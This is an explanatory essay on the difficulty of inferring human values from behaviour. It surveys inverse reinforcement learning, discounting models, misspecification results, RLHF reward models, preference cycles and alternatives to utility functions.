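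The first three rows of the table are almost that simple. For someone with a more complicated life, the first row becomes "he gets a reward of 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and he maximises", which is the construction a forum reader offered earlier in defence of utility functions. This row needs only a list of what he does and a line or two of extra code. The second row also needs two minus signs, and the third needs a rule that ignores the rewards.

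Even the correct explanation of a person's behaviour has a counterpart that reverses the person's values. For any decision procedure p and reward function R, we can define −p as the procedure that does with any rewards what p would do with their opposites. Then −p applied to −R produces exactly the same behaviour as p applied to R. The two descriptions differ only by a couple of signs, so they are about equally simple, and we can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

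Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation of human behaviour would be considerably more complex than the simplest ones, so a program that searches for the simplest explanation would avoid it. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to specify what counts as a mistake, and they cite Slovic and Tversky's finding that people disagree about this in Allais's choices. Their claim about complexity is plausible, but they offer it only as a conjecture. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently contrived language the correct pair could be the shortest.

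### What would break the tie

The program needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as choosing well. They compare the need for such assumptions to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

We can rule out the second row of the table by assuming that people usually do better by their own standards than they would by choosing at random, which hardly anyone would dispute. To rule out the third row, we have to assume that the man cares about some of the things he chooses between. We can't test this assumption by changing his rewards and watching whether he orders something else, because we can change the price of coffee but not how much he values it.

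The fourth row is much harder to dismiss, because it is quite ordinary for a man to order tea out of habit when he would enjoy coffee more. We might assume that people choose well when they choose slowly, or in an unfamiliar café where habit has less influence. We might also believe him if he says that he would rather have coffee. But speaking is behaviour too, and someone who wanted tea and always said the opposite of what he wanted would say the same thing, so we would also have to assume that people usually say what they want.

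A well-designed program can rule out the conclusion that people hate everything they choose. But the assumption that rules this out doesn't separate the first row from the fourth, which is the adviser's problem again. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Where people disagree, as they do about violations of independence, a program has no shared judgment to copy.

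### Assuming the wrong discount function

In practice, researchers choose a decision procedure in advance, usually the Boltzmann model with a constant discount rate. This goes wrong for the woman who takes $50 now over $100 in ten days, but prefers $100 in 40 days to $50 in 30 days.

Suppose a program assumes that she values money in proportion to its amount and discounts it exponentially. The first choice requires a rate above 6.9% a day and the second requires a rate below it, so the program has to treat at least one choice as noise. A very high rate fits the two choices better than a moderate one. At 23% a day, money loses nine-tenths of its value every ten days. The $50 now is worth $50 to her and the $100 in ten days is worth $10, so with β at 0.1 per dollar, the model predicts that she takes the $50 with a probability of 98%. In the second choice, the $50 is worth 5 cents and the $100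 is worth 1 cent. The difference is so small that the model predicts an almost even chance of either, and her choice of the $100 is treated as noise.

The program therefore gives her pair of choices a probability of 49%. Any rate below 6.9% would give them at most 25%. So it infers that she is extremely impatient and has no real preference about next month. If it managed her money, it would exchange $1,000 due in 30 days for $2 today, although on the hyperbolic schedule we gave her earlier, she would want at least $143.

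This program had to treat her later choice as noise because it was built on the assumption that her reward depended on the amount of money. A program with fewer restrictions on the reward can instead produce one that fits the choice. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a person who can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can then exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she gets the benefits later. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits and 0 for going home. She discounts hyperbolically, with D(t) = 1/(1 + t).

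- Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her, so it is better than going home.
- Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

People with the same rewards and the same discount function can behave differently because they plan differently. A resolute person buys a gym membership and exercises, because she keeps to her original plan. A naive person buys one expecting to exercise, but then goes home instead. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, so she never buys one.

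Suppose a program infers the naive person's values from her behaviour, assuming a constant discount rate. Paying for a membership and going home has a total reward of −1, which is worse than going straight home whatever the discount rate. The program can explain her behaviour by inferring that she enjoys buying gym memberships, and it might then buy her another one to help her.

The program would have no sign that anything was wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that as long as a person takes every available action at least occasionally, some reward function explains her behaviour perfectly under a standard noisy model. Rawat and Rust find one by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often she takes it. For the commuter, this gives −0.13 for the train and −2.12 for the bus, a difference of about 2,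 as before. These rewards describe her habits in different units. They fit perfectly, but they may wrongly predict what she will do or want in new circumstances, and making such predictions was the main reason for looking for rewards instead of copying her behaviour.

### Modelling temptation

A better approach is to include the departure from maximising in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that uses Bayes' rule to infer which combinations of utilities, discount rates, noise levels and beliefs about the world best explain what someone did. The possibilities it covers include naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, as well as people who don't discount at all.

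In their example, people walk through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but it leads past a doughnut shop, and she goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop. The program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. This makes sense if she is sophisticated and knows she would give in to the doughnuts on the shorter route.

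When someone eats doughnuts on two days and takes Beth's detour to the café on a third, the program still gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café. A program that does not model temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to make the same judgments. The 120 people who saw either Alice's or Beth's walk and knew that she had preferred the café in the past gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Participants who knew nothing about her past more often suggested that she didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, or that she liked the second one better. In the three-day case, 54% of 50 people thought the café was preferred. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with their program, but with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, it is also consistent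 with an even split.

These experiments show that the program's reasoning somewhat resembles people's. They can't show that its conclusions are right, because Alice is imaginary and has no real preferences to check them against. The program's design also assumes one side of the dispute about planning and temptation. It counts what Alice would choose without discounting as her real preference, and treats the pull of a nearby doughnut as a bias. As we saw, the present-bias model alone doesn't justify this normative assumption. Someone who thought the doughnut was the better lunch could design a program that explains the same walks.

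Evans and colleagues also had to allow for false beliefs. Someone who takes Beth's route might be avoiding doughnuts, or might be heading for a noodle shop that she doesn't know is closed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines this ambiguity more generally, including which actions observers can't rule out in new conditions when they are unsure how an agent thinks the world works.

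### When we know how she discounts

Suppose the program correctly models the woman at the gym as naive, with the discount function D(t) = 1/(1 + t), and has data on her making the same choices any number of times. Skalse and Abate prove that it still may not be able to infer what would be best for her if she discounted differently.

Their own example is enough to show why. Compare the original rewards with an alternative set:

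| | Buying | Exercising | Aftermath | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Alternative rewards | 1 | 14 | −30 | 0 |

With the alternative rewards, she enjoys exercise and suffers for it later. Once she has a membership, exercising is worth 14 − 30/2 = −1 to her, as before. At the start, her best plan is to buy the membership and go home, which is worth 1, the same as her best plan before. Since every action has the same value to her at each point as it did with the original rewards, she behaves identically, even if her choices are noisy. But if we don't discount, exercising is good for her with the original rewards, which total 13, and bad for her with the alternative rewards, which total −15.

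Skalse and Abate show that the same problem arises in nearly every environment whenever the person weights the next step, relative to the present, differently from how we want to weight it. It can arise with exponential as well as hyperbolic discounting. If someone discounts exponentially by half at each step, her behaviour doesn't determine what would be best for her at a discount factor of 0.9. The problem matters if a machine is supposed to favour her long-term plans over her impulses, as many people would want, but not if it only has to do what she would do herself.

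We could get round this by observing her in a second environment, since each theorem concerns behaviour in only one. Offered the aftermath of exercise without the exercise, she would accept if she had the original rewards and refuse if she had the alternative ones. Rawat and Rust describe a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments determine the rewards of an exponential discounter with a known discount rate, up to a constant. Common sense also helps, since few people dread being fit. But this is another assumption about what people value, and the program couldn't have learned it from watching her at the gym.

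### What does a wrong model cost?

No model of human behaviour will be fully accurate, so we need to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models are robust to, assuming unlimited data. They count a model as robust to an error if the inferred rewards and the true rewards have the same best plans.

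A program that assumes perfect maximisation tolerates no errors. The Boltzmann model finds the right plans as long as the person takes every action occasionally and the best action most often, however she divides her remaining choices. If we need the rewards to rank all plans correctly, and not just to identify the best ones, the only error the model tolerates is a wrong value of β.

This covers carelessness but not temptation. The commuter who sometimes takes the bus by mistake satisfies the condition. Someone who goes home most evenings instead of exercising, when exercising would be best for her, doesn't satisfy it, and neither does a smoker who wants to quit but usually smokes.

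Skalse and Abate also found that almost no plausible model tolerates a wrong discount factor. In the café example, if a program uses a factor of 0.9, an extra 9 for walking in and a loss of 10 at the next step cancel out, so the program can't determine whether her reward function includes them. But if her factor is 0.5, the loss counts for only 5, and walking in is worth an extra 4 to her. The reward functions with and without these changes may then lead to different plans. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, because researchers usually pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

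The theorem, however, requires the best plans to be exactly the same. The paper acknowledges that if the assumed factor is nearly right, the recommended plans will presumably be similar to the best ones. In a second paper on misspecification, published in 2024, Skalse and Abate relaxed the requirement by measuring how far the inferred rewards are from the true ones. They still concluded that mild errors in the model can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards.

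Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a more mixed conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They proved that a small unmodelled bias in behaviour can make the inferred rewards arbitrarily wrong, but that under further conditions the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model. The Boltzmann formula shows how a small change could matter so much. If the commuter takes the train on 99% of days, β times the difference in value is 4.6. If she takes it on 99.99% of days, it is 9.2. A change in her behaviour on about one day in a hundred therefore doubles the inferred strength of her preference.

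*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more optimistic result for people who are only slightly mistaken. Suppose someone's behaviour in every environment fits the noisy model, but with rewards that differ a little from what she really wants. A program acting on the rewards it learns from her will then do about as well in a new environment as she would. But this requires a single set of rewards, close to her true ones, that explains her behaviour everywhere. The woman at the gym may have no such set, because her departures come from how she discounts.

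### When irrational people are easier to read

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulations to measure how much a wrong model of a person's biases worsens estimates of their rewards. They simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, hyperbolic discounting and a version of loss aversion. A program then estimated each person's rewards from their behaviour, using either the correct model of the bias or the Boltzmann model. They didn't use real people because checking the estimates would require knowing a real person's true rewards, which an experimenter could only infer by making assumptions about that person's biases.

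When the program wrongly assumed the Boltzmann model, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person in a maze walks to a small reward nearby because she hasn't considered a larger one further away. The program assumes she has considered both and infers that the larger reward can't be much better.

With the correct model, some degree of almost every bias Chan and colleagues tried made people's rewards easier to infer than those of a perfectly rational person. They had expected the opposite. In one simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic, and the program had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their rewards were, so the program learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road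 to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, so watching them narrowed the four possibilities to about two.

This makes sense because good plans are often good for many purposes. Almost everyone should avoid swerving off the road, so we learn little about what people want from seeing them do so. A short-sighted person's mistakes depend more on what she wants.

The finding doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's, because Chan and colleagues gave the program each person's decision procedure. Researchers don't start with this information about real people. Chan and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that the program often didn't need all of it. When given the kind of bias but not its strength, the program usually still did better than with the Boltzmann model. It also did better when it assumed one form of short-sightedness and the person had another. So a hyperbolic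 model with the wrong parameter may be much more useful than an exponential one, although the evidence comes entirely from simulated people in simple environments.

Learning the bias from data has proved difficult. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, but Chan and colleagues report that it improved very little on assuming the Boltzmann model. Shah's team attributed this to their neural network being unreliable.

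### Learning, reasons and attention

Most of these methods also assume that a person behaves the same way throughout. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and infers the rewards of someone who is still finding out what she likes. A newcomer to a town may try six restaurants in her first week and then go to one of them every Friday. A program that treats all her visits alike will give too much weight to the five she disliked. Her later choices are better evidence of what she likes, provided she has learned something by then.

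Even correct rewards can leave out something important about a person's values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated and values not having flu. A utility function can record both facts, but it can't record that she values the vaccination because it prevents flu. If the vaccine stopped working, she would no longer want it, but a program that had learned only how much she valued each might keep booking vaccinations for her.

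Behaviour may also be uninformative about things the person wasn't paying attention to. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a cup across a room and concentrates on keeping it away from a laptop. She may tilt the cup without noticing, and the robot shouldn't infer that she doesn't mind spills. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes that the robot ask her about features her demonstrations leave unclear. When she gives a new demonstration, the program uses a high β for the features it asked about and a low one for the others, while keeping the same underlying rewards. This uses a sensible assumption about attention to separate what she values from what she overlooked. But the researchers chose the high and low values of β by testing them on simulated feedback, so the method still depends on a guess about how carefully real people attend to what a robot has asked.

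## What can a value learner use besides one utility function and one discount rate?

Companies that build chatbots learn what people want mainly by asking them to compare answers. Raters see two of a chatbot's answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a program called a reward model to give each answer a single score that predicts these choices. Finally, they adjust the chatbot's language model, the program that generates its text, so that its answers score higher. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

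Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is the Boltzmann formula from the previous section with two options and β equal to 1. A score difference of 1 implies that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 implies 88%. The scores are a utility function over answers. They need no discount rate, because raters judge each answer as a whole.

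### Fitting scores to a cycle

Suppose raters compare three answers and prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% preference within every pair.

To see why, suppose the scores start equal and then change slightly. Let d₁ = r(A) − r(B), d₂ = r(B) − r(C) and d₃ = r(C) − r(A). Training maximises the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the raters' choices. For each pair, a small difference d changes this average by about (0.7 − 0.5)d, so the total change is about 0.2(d₁ + d₂ + d₃). The three differences always add up to zero, so no small change improves the fit. No large change does either, because the average has only one peak.

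Training a language model on these scores does not favour any of the three answers. If the model ends up giving A, 70% of raters would have preferred C.

The scores also depend on which answers the raters compared. If nobody had compared A with C, the best fit would put A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C. The model would then predict that 84% of raters prefer A to C, although 70% prefer C. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that whenever no scores fit the raters' preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each answer appears in the data.

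### Cycles from consistent people

A cycle in the data doesn't mean that any rater is inconsistent. Suppose three people rank the answers as follows:

- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. The supervisor who chose her meeting place by where she was teaching produced the same frequencies, but her three rankings came from three days rather than three people. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar example to show that the Bradley-Terry model can fail for a group even if it fits every member.

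Pooling people with consistent rankings can't produce every cycle, though. The triangle inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues used for one person's changing rankings also applies to a group. If 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A, the left-hand side is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. Consistent rankings can produce a symmetric cycle of at most two-thirds. If a large sample showed a cycle of 70%, we would need another explanation, such as different raters judging different pairs.

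Even without a cycle, disagreement among raters can give the highest score to an answer that most of them rank below another. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's average rate of winning. If raters compare all pairs equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. So B gets the highest score. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) connects this with the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for every option it beats. This result may be reasonable, since nobody ranks B last, but the developers who chose the formula didn't necessarily mean to choose a voting rule.

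### How much of this appears in real feedback?

Developers often treat cycles in preferences as errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, accepts that human preferences are often intransitive but uses the Bradley-Terry model as a "smooth surrogate" for them. If some raters' labels create cycles that contradict a more trusted reward model, the Skywork developers correct those labels or give them less weight. This makes sense if the cycles come from careless labelling, but otherwise it removes evidence that the raters' preferences are intransitive.

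The best data on cycles come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on the answers of two anonymous language models. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models and measured how much of the pattern was cyclic. Some cycles would appear by chance, so it also simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores. The real votes were more cyclic than almost all of the simulated ones (p = 0.008), but the departure from the Bradley-Terry model was small. The result is also weak evidence about individuals, because the votes combine many people and many questions, and one language model might do better on poems while another does better on computer code.

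A second study of the same website, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), found a different problem in 1.8 million votes. Votes between two versions of one language model were 1.37 times as decisive as the versions' scores implied. Choice theorists have long expected choices between similar options to be more decisive than scores imply. For example, someone who can't decide between holidays in Paris and Rome will still certainly prefer Paris with a free breakfast to Paris without one, because the two Paris holidays differ in nothing else. Correcting for similarity improved the predictions but hardly changed the models' ranking.

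Professional designers showed even less sign of cycles. In *TASTE* (2026), they judged computer-generated graphics on nine criteria. If the designers had ranked the graphics at random, their majority preferences would have formed a cycle 21% of the time. The actual rate was no higher than 21% for any criterion, and significantly lower for four. Factions like our three people would have produced more cycles than random rankings do, so the designers probably shared a weak common ranking, with a lot of noise.

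Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and the models' repeated comparisons can also form cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes such cycles to a mixture of several consistent rankings, as Regenwetter and colleagues did for people's choices.

Inconsistent answers to similar questions seem to be a larger problem than cycles. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets in which people scored a language model's answers or the harmfulness of requests, and found that the typical rater often treated similar prompts inconsistently. A more flexible formula would only reproduce these inconsistent answers more faithfully.

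### Comparing answers without scoring them

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first. It can predict 70% for every pair in our cycle because it doesn't derive its predictions from scores. But without scores, the language model can't be trained to give the highest-scoring answer, so Munos and colleagues use a training goal from game theory instead.

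Imagine a contest in which two players each submit an answer and a randomly chosen rater picks the winner. A player's policy π gives each possible answer a probability. Munos and colleagues look for the policy

π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)],

which does as well as possible against the rival policy π′ that is hardest to beat. This policy is a Nash equilibrium, and no rival beats it more than half the time. In our cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. Against a rival who always answers A, it wins 50% of the time when it answers A, 30% when it answers B and 70% when it answers C, which averages 50%.

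One advantage of the equilibrium policy is that small changes in the population of raters change it only slightly. Suppose 34% of raters have the first person's ranking and 33% have each of the others. Then A has the highest Bradley-Terry score, and a language model that maximised the score would always answer A. If 1% of raters switched from the first ranking to the second, it would always answer B. The equilibrium policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of 34%, 32% and 34% before the switch, and 34%, 34% and 32% after it. In practice, developers also penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which makes the jump from A to B much less abrupt.

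In an experiment on summarising text, Munos and colleagues' best program beat one trained with a reward model about 60% of the time. However, another language model judged the summaries, and Munos and colleagues say the experiment was not meant to show that their method is superior.

Several later methods use the same idea. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, the language model approaches the equilibrium by competing against itself. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) represents the comparisons as a network of answers joined by weighted arrows, which can also preserve cycles.

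*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores and adds a separate term for cycles. It represents each answer by a score and a direction, which we can picture as a point on a circle. The logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to another is the difference between their scores plus a term that depends on the angle between their directions. If we give our three answers equal scores and place them 120° apart, the angle term can favour A over B, B over C and C over A equally. With the right scale, each of these preferences has a probability of 70%.

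This model learned artificial cycles that Huang and colleagues built into their data. With a small language model, it averaged 57.6% on a standard test of reward models, compared with 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With a larger one, it averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1%. These gains are modest and may not come from cycles in people's preferences. In one version with the larger model, removing a supposedly important part of the design raised the average by about 0.6 points.

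When no answer wins a majority against every other, the equilibrium policy has to randomise, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. That may be acceptable for restaurant suggestions, but it would alarm someone who asked the same medical question twice and got different answers. The paper proposes instead that one policy commit to an answer and a second respond to it. In our cycle, if the first policy answered A, the second could offer C as an improvement.

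The second drawback is that a majority can always get its way. In the group divided 60 to 40, the equilibrium policy always answers A, although 40% of people rank it last. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* instead aims for policies that reflect each group's share of the population, which here would mean answering A 60% of the time and B 40%. Bradley-Terry scores favour B. We couldn't work out which of these three results is right from any amount of data on people's preferences, because the people disagree and choosing a result requires a view about what is fair.

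### Hidden differences between raters

If raters disagree because they have different needs, it would be better to find out who wants what, but we often can't learn this from pairwise comparisons. Suppose half of a group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them A, C, B and half B, C, A. Everyone's second choice is B in the first group and C in the second, but the pooled comparisons are identical. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify the types of rater in general, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Linking several comparisons to the same rater would also help in our example, just as Birnbaum needed to know which answers a person had given in the same round.

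We may be able to detect that the groups exist even when we can't identify them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, gives each answer a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. The distribution reflects "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's judgment but doesn't appear in the data, such as who the rater is or what instructions they received.

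Suppose some raters judge answers by how helpful they are and others by how harmless they are. An answer that explains how to pick a lock may have an average utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, while a refusal has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A program that uses only averages picks the explanation. A cautious program could subtract the standard deviation from the average, which gives −4 for the explanation and −1 for the refusal, so it would pick the refusal.

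Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this idea on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot break its rules. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher about 25% of the time. When one of their distributional models rated each answer by the low end of that answer's score distribution, this fell to about 13%, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness. Caution suits this case because the harm is serious, but the same rule would also lower the score of any answer that people disagree about, including an honest answer to a political question.

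Distributions of utility can also produce cycles. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one option is equally likely to be worth 2, 4 or 9, a second 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7. If we draw the values independently, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine combinations. So a developer who represents each answer by a distribution still has to decide how to choose between distributions.

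Raters may also want the same things but choose with different amounts of care. *Relatively Rational* assumes that all raters share one utility function but have different values of β in the Boltzmann formula. If one rater chooses A over B 88% of the time and another 73%, their log-odds are about 2 and 1, so the first rater's β is twice the second's. The program can then give the first rater's choices more weight. But if the second rater actually likes A less than the first does, the program will wrongly treat that difference in taste as carelessness.

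### Using prospect theory

A value learner could also allow for how people depart from expected utility under risk. If a program assumes expected utility, it has to conclude that £1,000 is worth at least 100 times as much as £50 to the woman who pays £50 for a 1% chance of £1,000. If it instead assumes that she gives a 1% chance a weight of 5%, it can conclude that £1,000 is worth 20 times as much to her, in proportion to the amount. But when the program acts for her, it has the adviser's problem of whether to correct her weights or respect them, which prospect theory doesn't settle.

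The best-known application of prospect theory to language models is *KTO* (2024), named after Kahneman and Tversky and written by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues. Raters only have to mark each answer as good or bad, and training makes the model more likely to give the good answers and less likely to give the bad ones. Each further change brings less benefit as an answer's probability moves away from a reference point, much as each extra pound matters less in prospect theory. Developers can also give bad answers more weight than good ones, which corresponds to loss aversion.

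Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or outperformed a leading method based on pairwise comparisons, in language models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. This is useful because marking one answer is easier than comparing two. But it is weak evidence about human values, because a formula can train a language model well without describing what its users care about. KTO's formula also uses the shape of prospect theory's value function but leaves out decision weights, and nobody in the experiment chose between gambles.

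### When a rater can't compare

Most of these methods require a rater to choose one answer from each pair or, in some cases, call it a tie. But sometimes a rater can't compare the two answers. Take the woman who was torn between a job as a lawyer (A) and a place in an orchestra (B), and just as torn when the lawyer's job paid $500 more (A+). If we force her to choose, she may pick B half the time against both A and A+, but she always picks A+ over A.

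Bradley-Terry scores can't reproduce this. The best fit places A+ above B and B above A by equal amounts, and predicts that she will choose A+ over B 68% of the time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a machine learning from her, because she may reverse her choice when she sees the same pair again.

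A set of utility functions represents her better. We say that she prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. Two functions are enough here:

| | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Second function | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, but only one ranks B above A and A+. In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that preferences over lotteries can be represented this way if they satisfy a suitable version of continuity and the other VNM axioms except completeness.

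To learn a set of utility functions, developers would have to let raters say that they can't compare two answers. Some raters would probably use this option to avoid thinking. The machine also needs a rule for what to do when the functions rank options differently. It could ask the user, leave things as they are, or pick either option and follow Thornley's policy of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. If the set is large, a machine that asks will ask about almost everything, and the user might reasonably decide that it isn't much help.

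### More than one discount rate

A program that manages someone's time or money also has to weigh future rewards against present ones, and it can use more than one exponential rate to do so. In 2019, William Fedus and colleagues trained programs to estimate future rewards at many exponential rates and combine the estimates to approximate hyperbolic discounting. Learning at several rates often helped the programs play Atari games better. But as we saw, someone who reapplies a hyperbolic schedule each day will abandon her plans, and a machine that copied her schedule would do the same.

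The same difficulty arises if a person discounts different goods at different rates. Suppose a woman can spend each evening watching television, which is worth 1 to her and which she discounts by half each day, or practising the piano, which is worth 0.8 and which she discounts by a tenth each day. Tonight, television is worth more. Tomorrow's television is worth 0.5 to her now and tomorrow's practice 0.72, and practice is also worth more on every later day. Her best plan is therefore to watch television tonight and practise every evening after that, which is worth 1 + 7.2 = 8.2. But if a machine applies the original weights afresh each evening, it will always choose television tonight and practice from tomorrow. She will therefore never practise, and watching television every evening is worth only 2 by her original weights.

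In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), Silviu Pitis proved that if a machine combines objectives with different discount rates, its rewards generally have to depend on the past as well as on the current situation and action. The proof starts from axioms like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

His solution needs only one extra number for each objective, to record how much its weight has already shrunk. The machine continues from that number. On the second evening, television has a weight of 0.5 and practice has a weight of 0.9. Practice then scores 0.72 and television 0.5, so the machine keeps to the plan.

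The drawback is that the more patient objective gradually comes to dominate. After ten days, television's weight relative to practice has fallen to about 0.3% of its starting value, so the machine will hardly ever let her watch any. The result also depends on when she switched the machine on. Had she done so a week later, it would have chosen a different evening for her tonight. The couple who kept the weights they first gave each date had the same problem, which suggests that consistency alone is a poor reason to keep such a plan for years.

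### Building a utility function from fragments

All of these methods give up something in the standard model. Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann showed how little behaviour reveals by itself, proposed in 2019 keeping the utility function but constructing it rather than assuming that people already have one. His research agenda starts from partial preferences, which a person has when she imagines two situations that differ in a few respects and judges one better. For example, a commuter may imagine having a seat and having to stand, and prefer the seat, without considering the rest of the world.

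Armstrong's procedure would collect many such judgments, put them on a common scale and add them up. Where they conflict, it would use the person's preferences about their own preferences, or meta-preferences. For example, a smoker's wish that he didn't want cigarettes would reduce the weight of his desire for them. Armstrong hopes the resulting utility function would be good enough to avoid disasters, but he doesn't claim it would be uniquely correct.

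This approach allows for people's judgments being local and sometimes contradictory. But it is a research programme, not a working system, and much depends on details such as how preferences are scaled. Suppose a woman cares equally about pay and music. A law job pays £60,000 and has no music, while an orchestra pays £30,000 and offers 20 hours of music a week. If we score pay and music from 0 for the worst available job to 1 for the best, the jobs are tied at 1 each. Now add a bank job that pays £210,000 and has no music. The law job's score for pay falls to 30/180, or about 0.17, while the orchestra still gets 1 for music. The orchestra now scores much higher than the law job, although neither job has changed. A different way of scaling would avoid this but require its own assumptions, and her partial preferences don't determine which to use.

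### Should preferences be the target at all?

Some critics think preferences are the wrong starting point, even if we model them better. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values and found that most rely on preferences instead of defining values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this approach preferentist. In Smart and colleagues' summary, the approach assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that we can make AI safe by aligning it with data about preferences.

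Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all three assumptions, partly because of the problems with expected utility described in earlier sections. They argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that everyone affected should have a say in those norms. For example, a student may prefer that a tutoring program write her essay. A good tutor wouldn't do it, and we can explain why without finding a hidden preference in the student. This view also seems to describe raters' work better. Raters usually judge answers to other people's questions by a developer's guidelines, so their choices reflect what they think a good assistant should do more than what they want for themselves.

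*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, calls for "thick" models of value. A utility function records how much someone wants something, but not whether she sees the desire as a passing impulse or a lasting commitment. A thick model would represent this difference, and the reasons and social practices that give her values their meaning, so that a machine could apply those values in new situations. This could help with Miriam, whose reason for being vaccinated was to avoid flu. But it is still mostly a proposal, and someone has to decide which of a person's desires count as lasting commitments.

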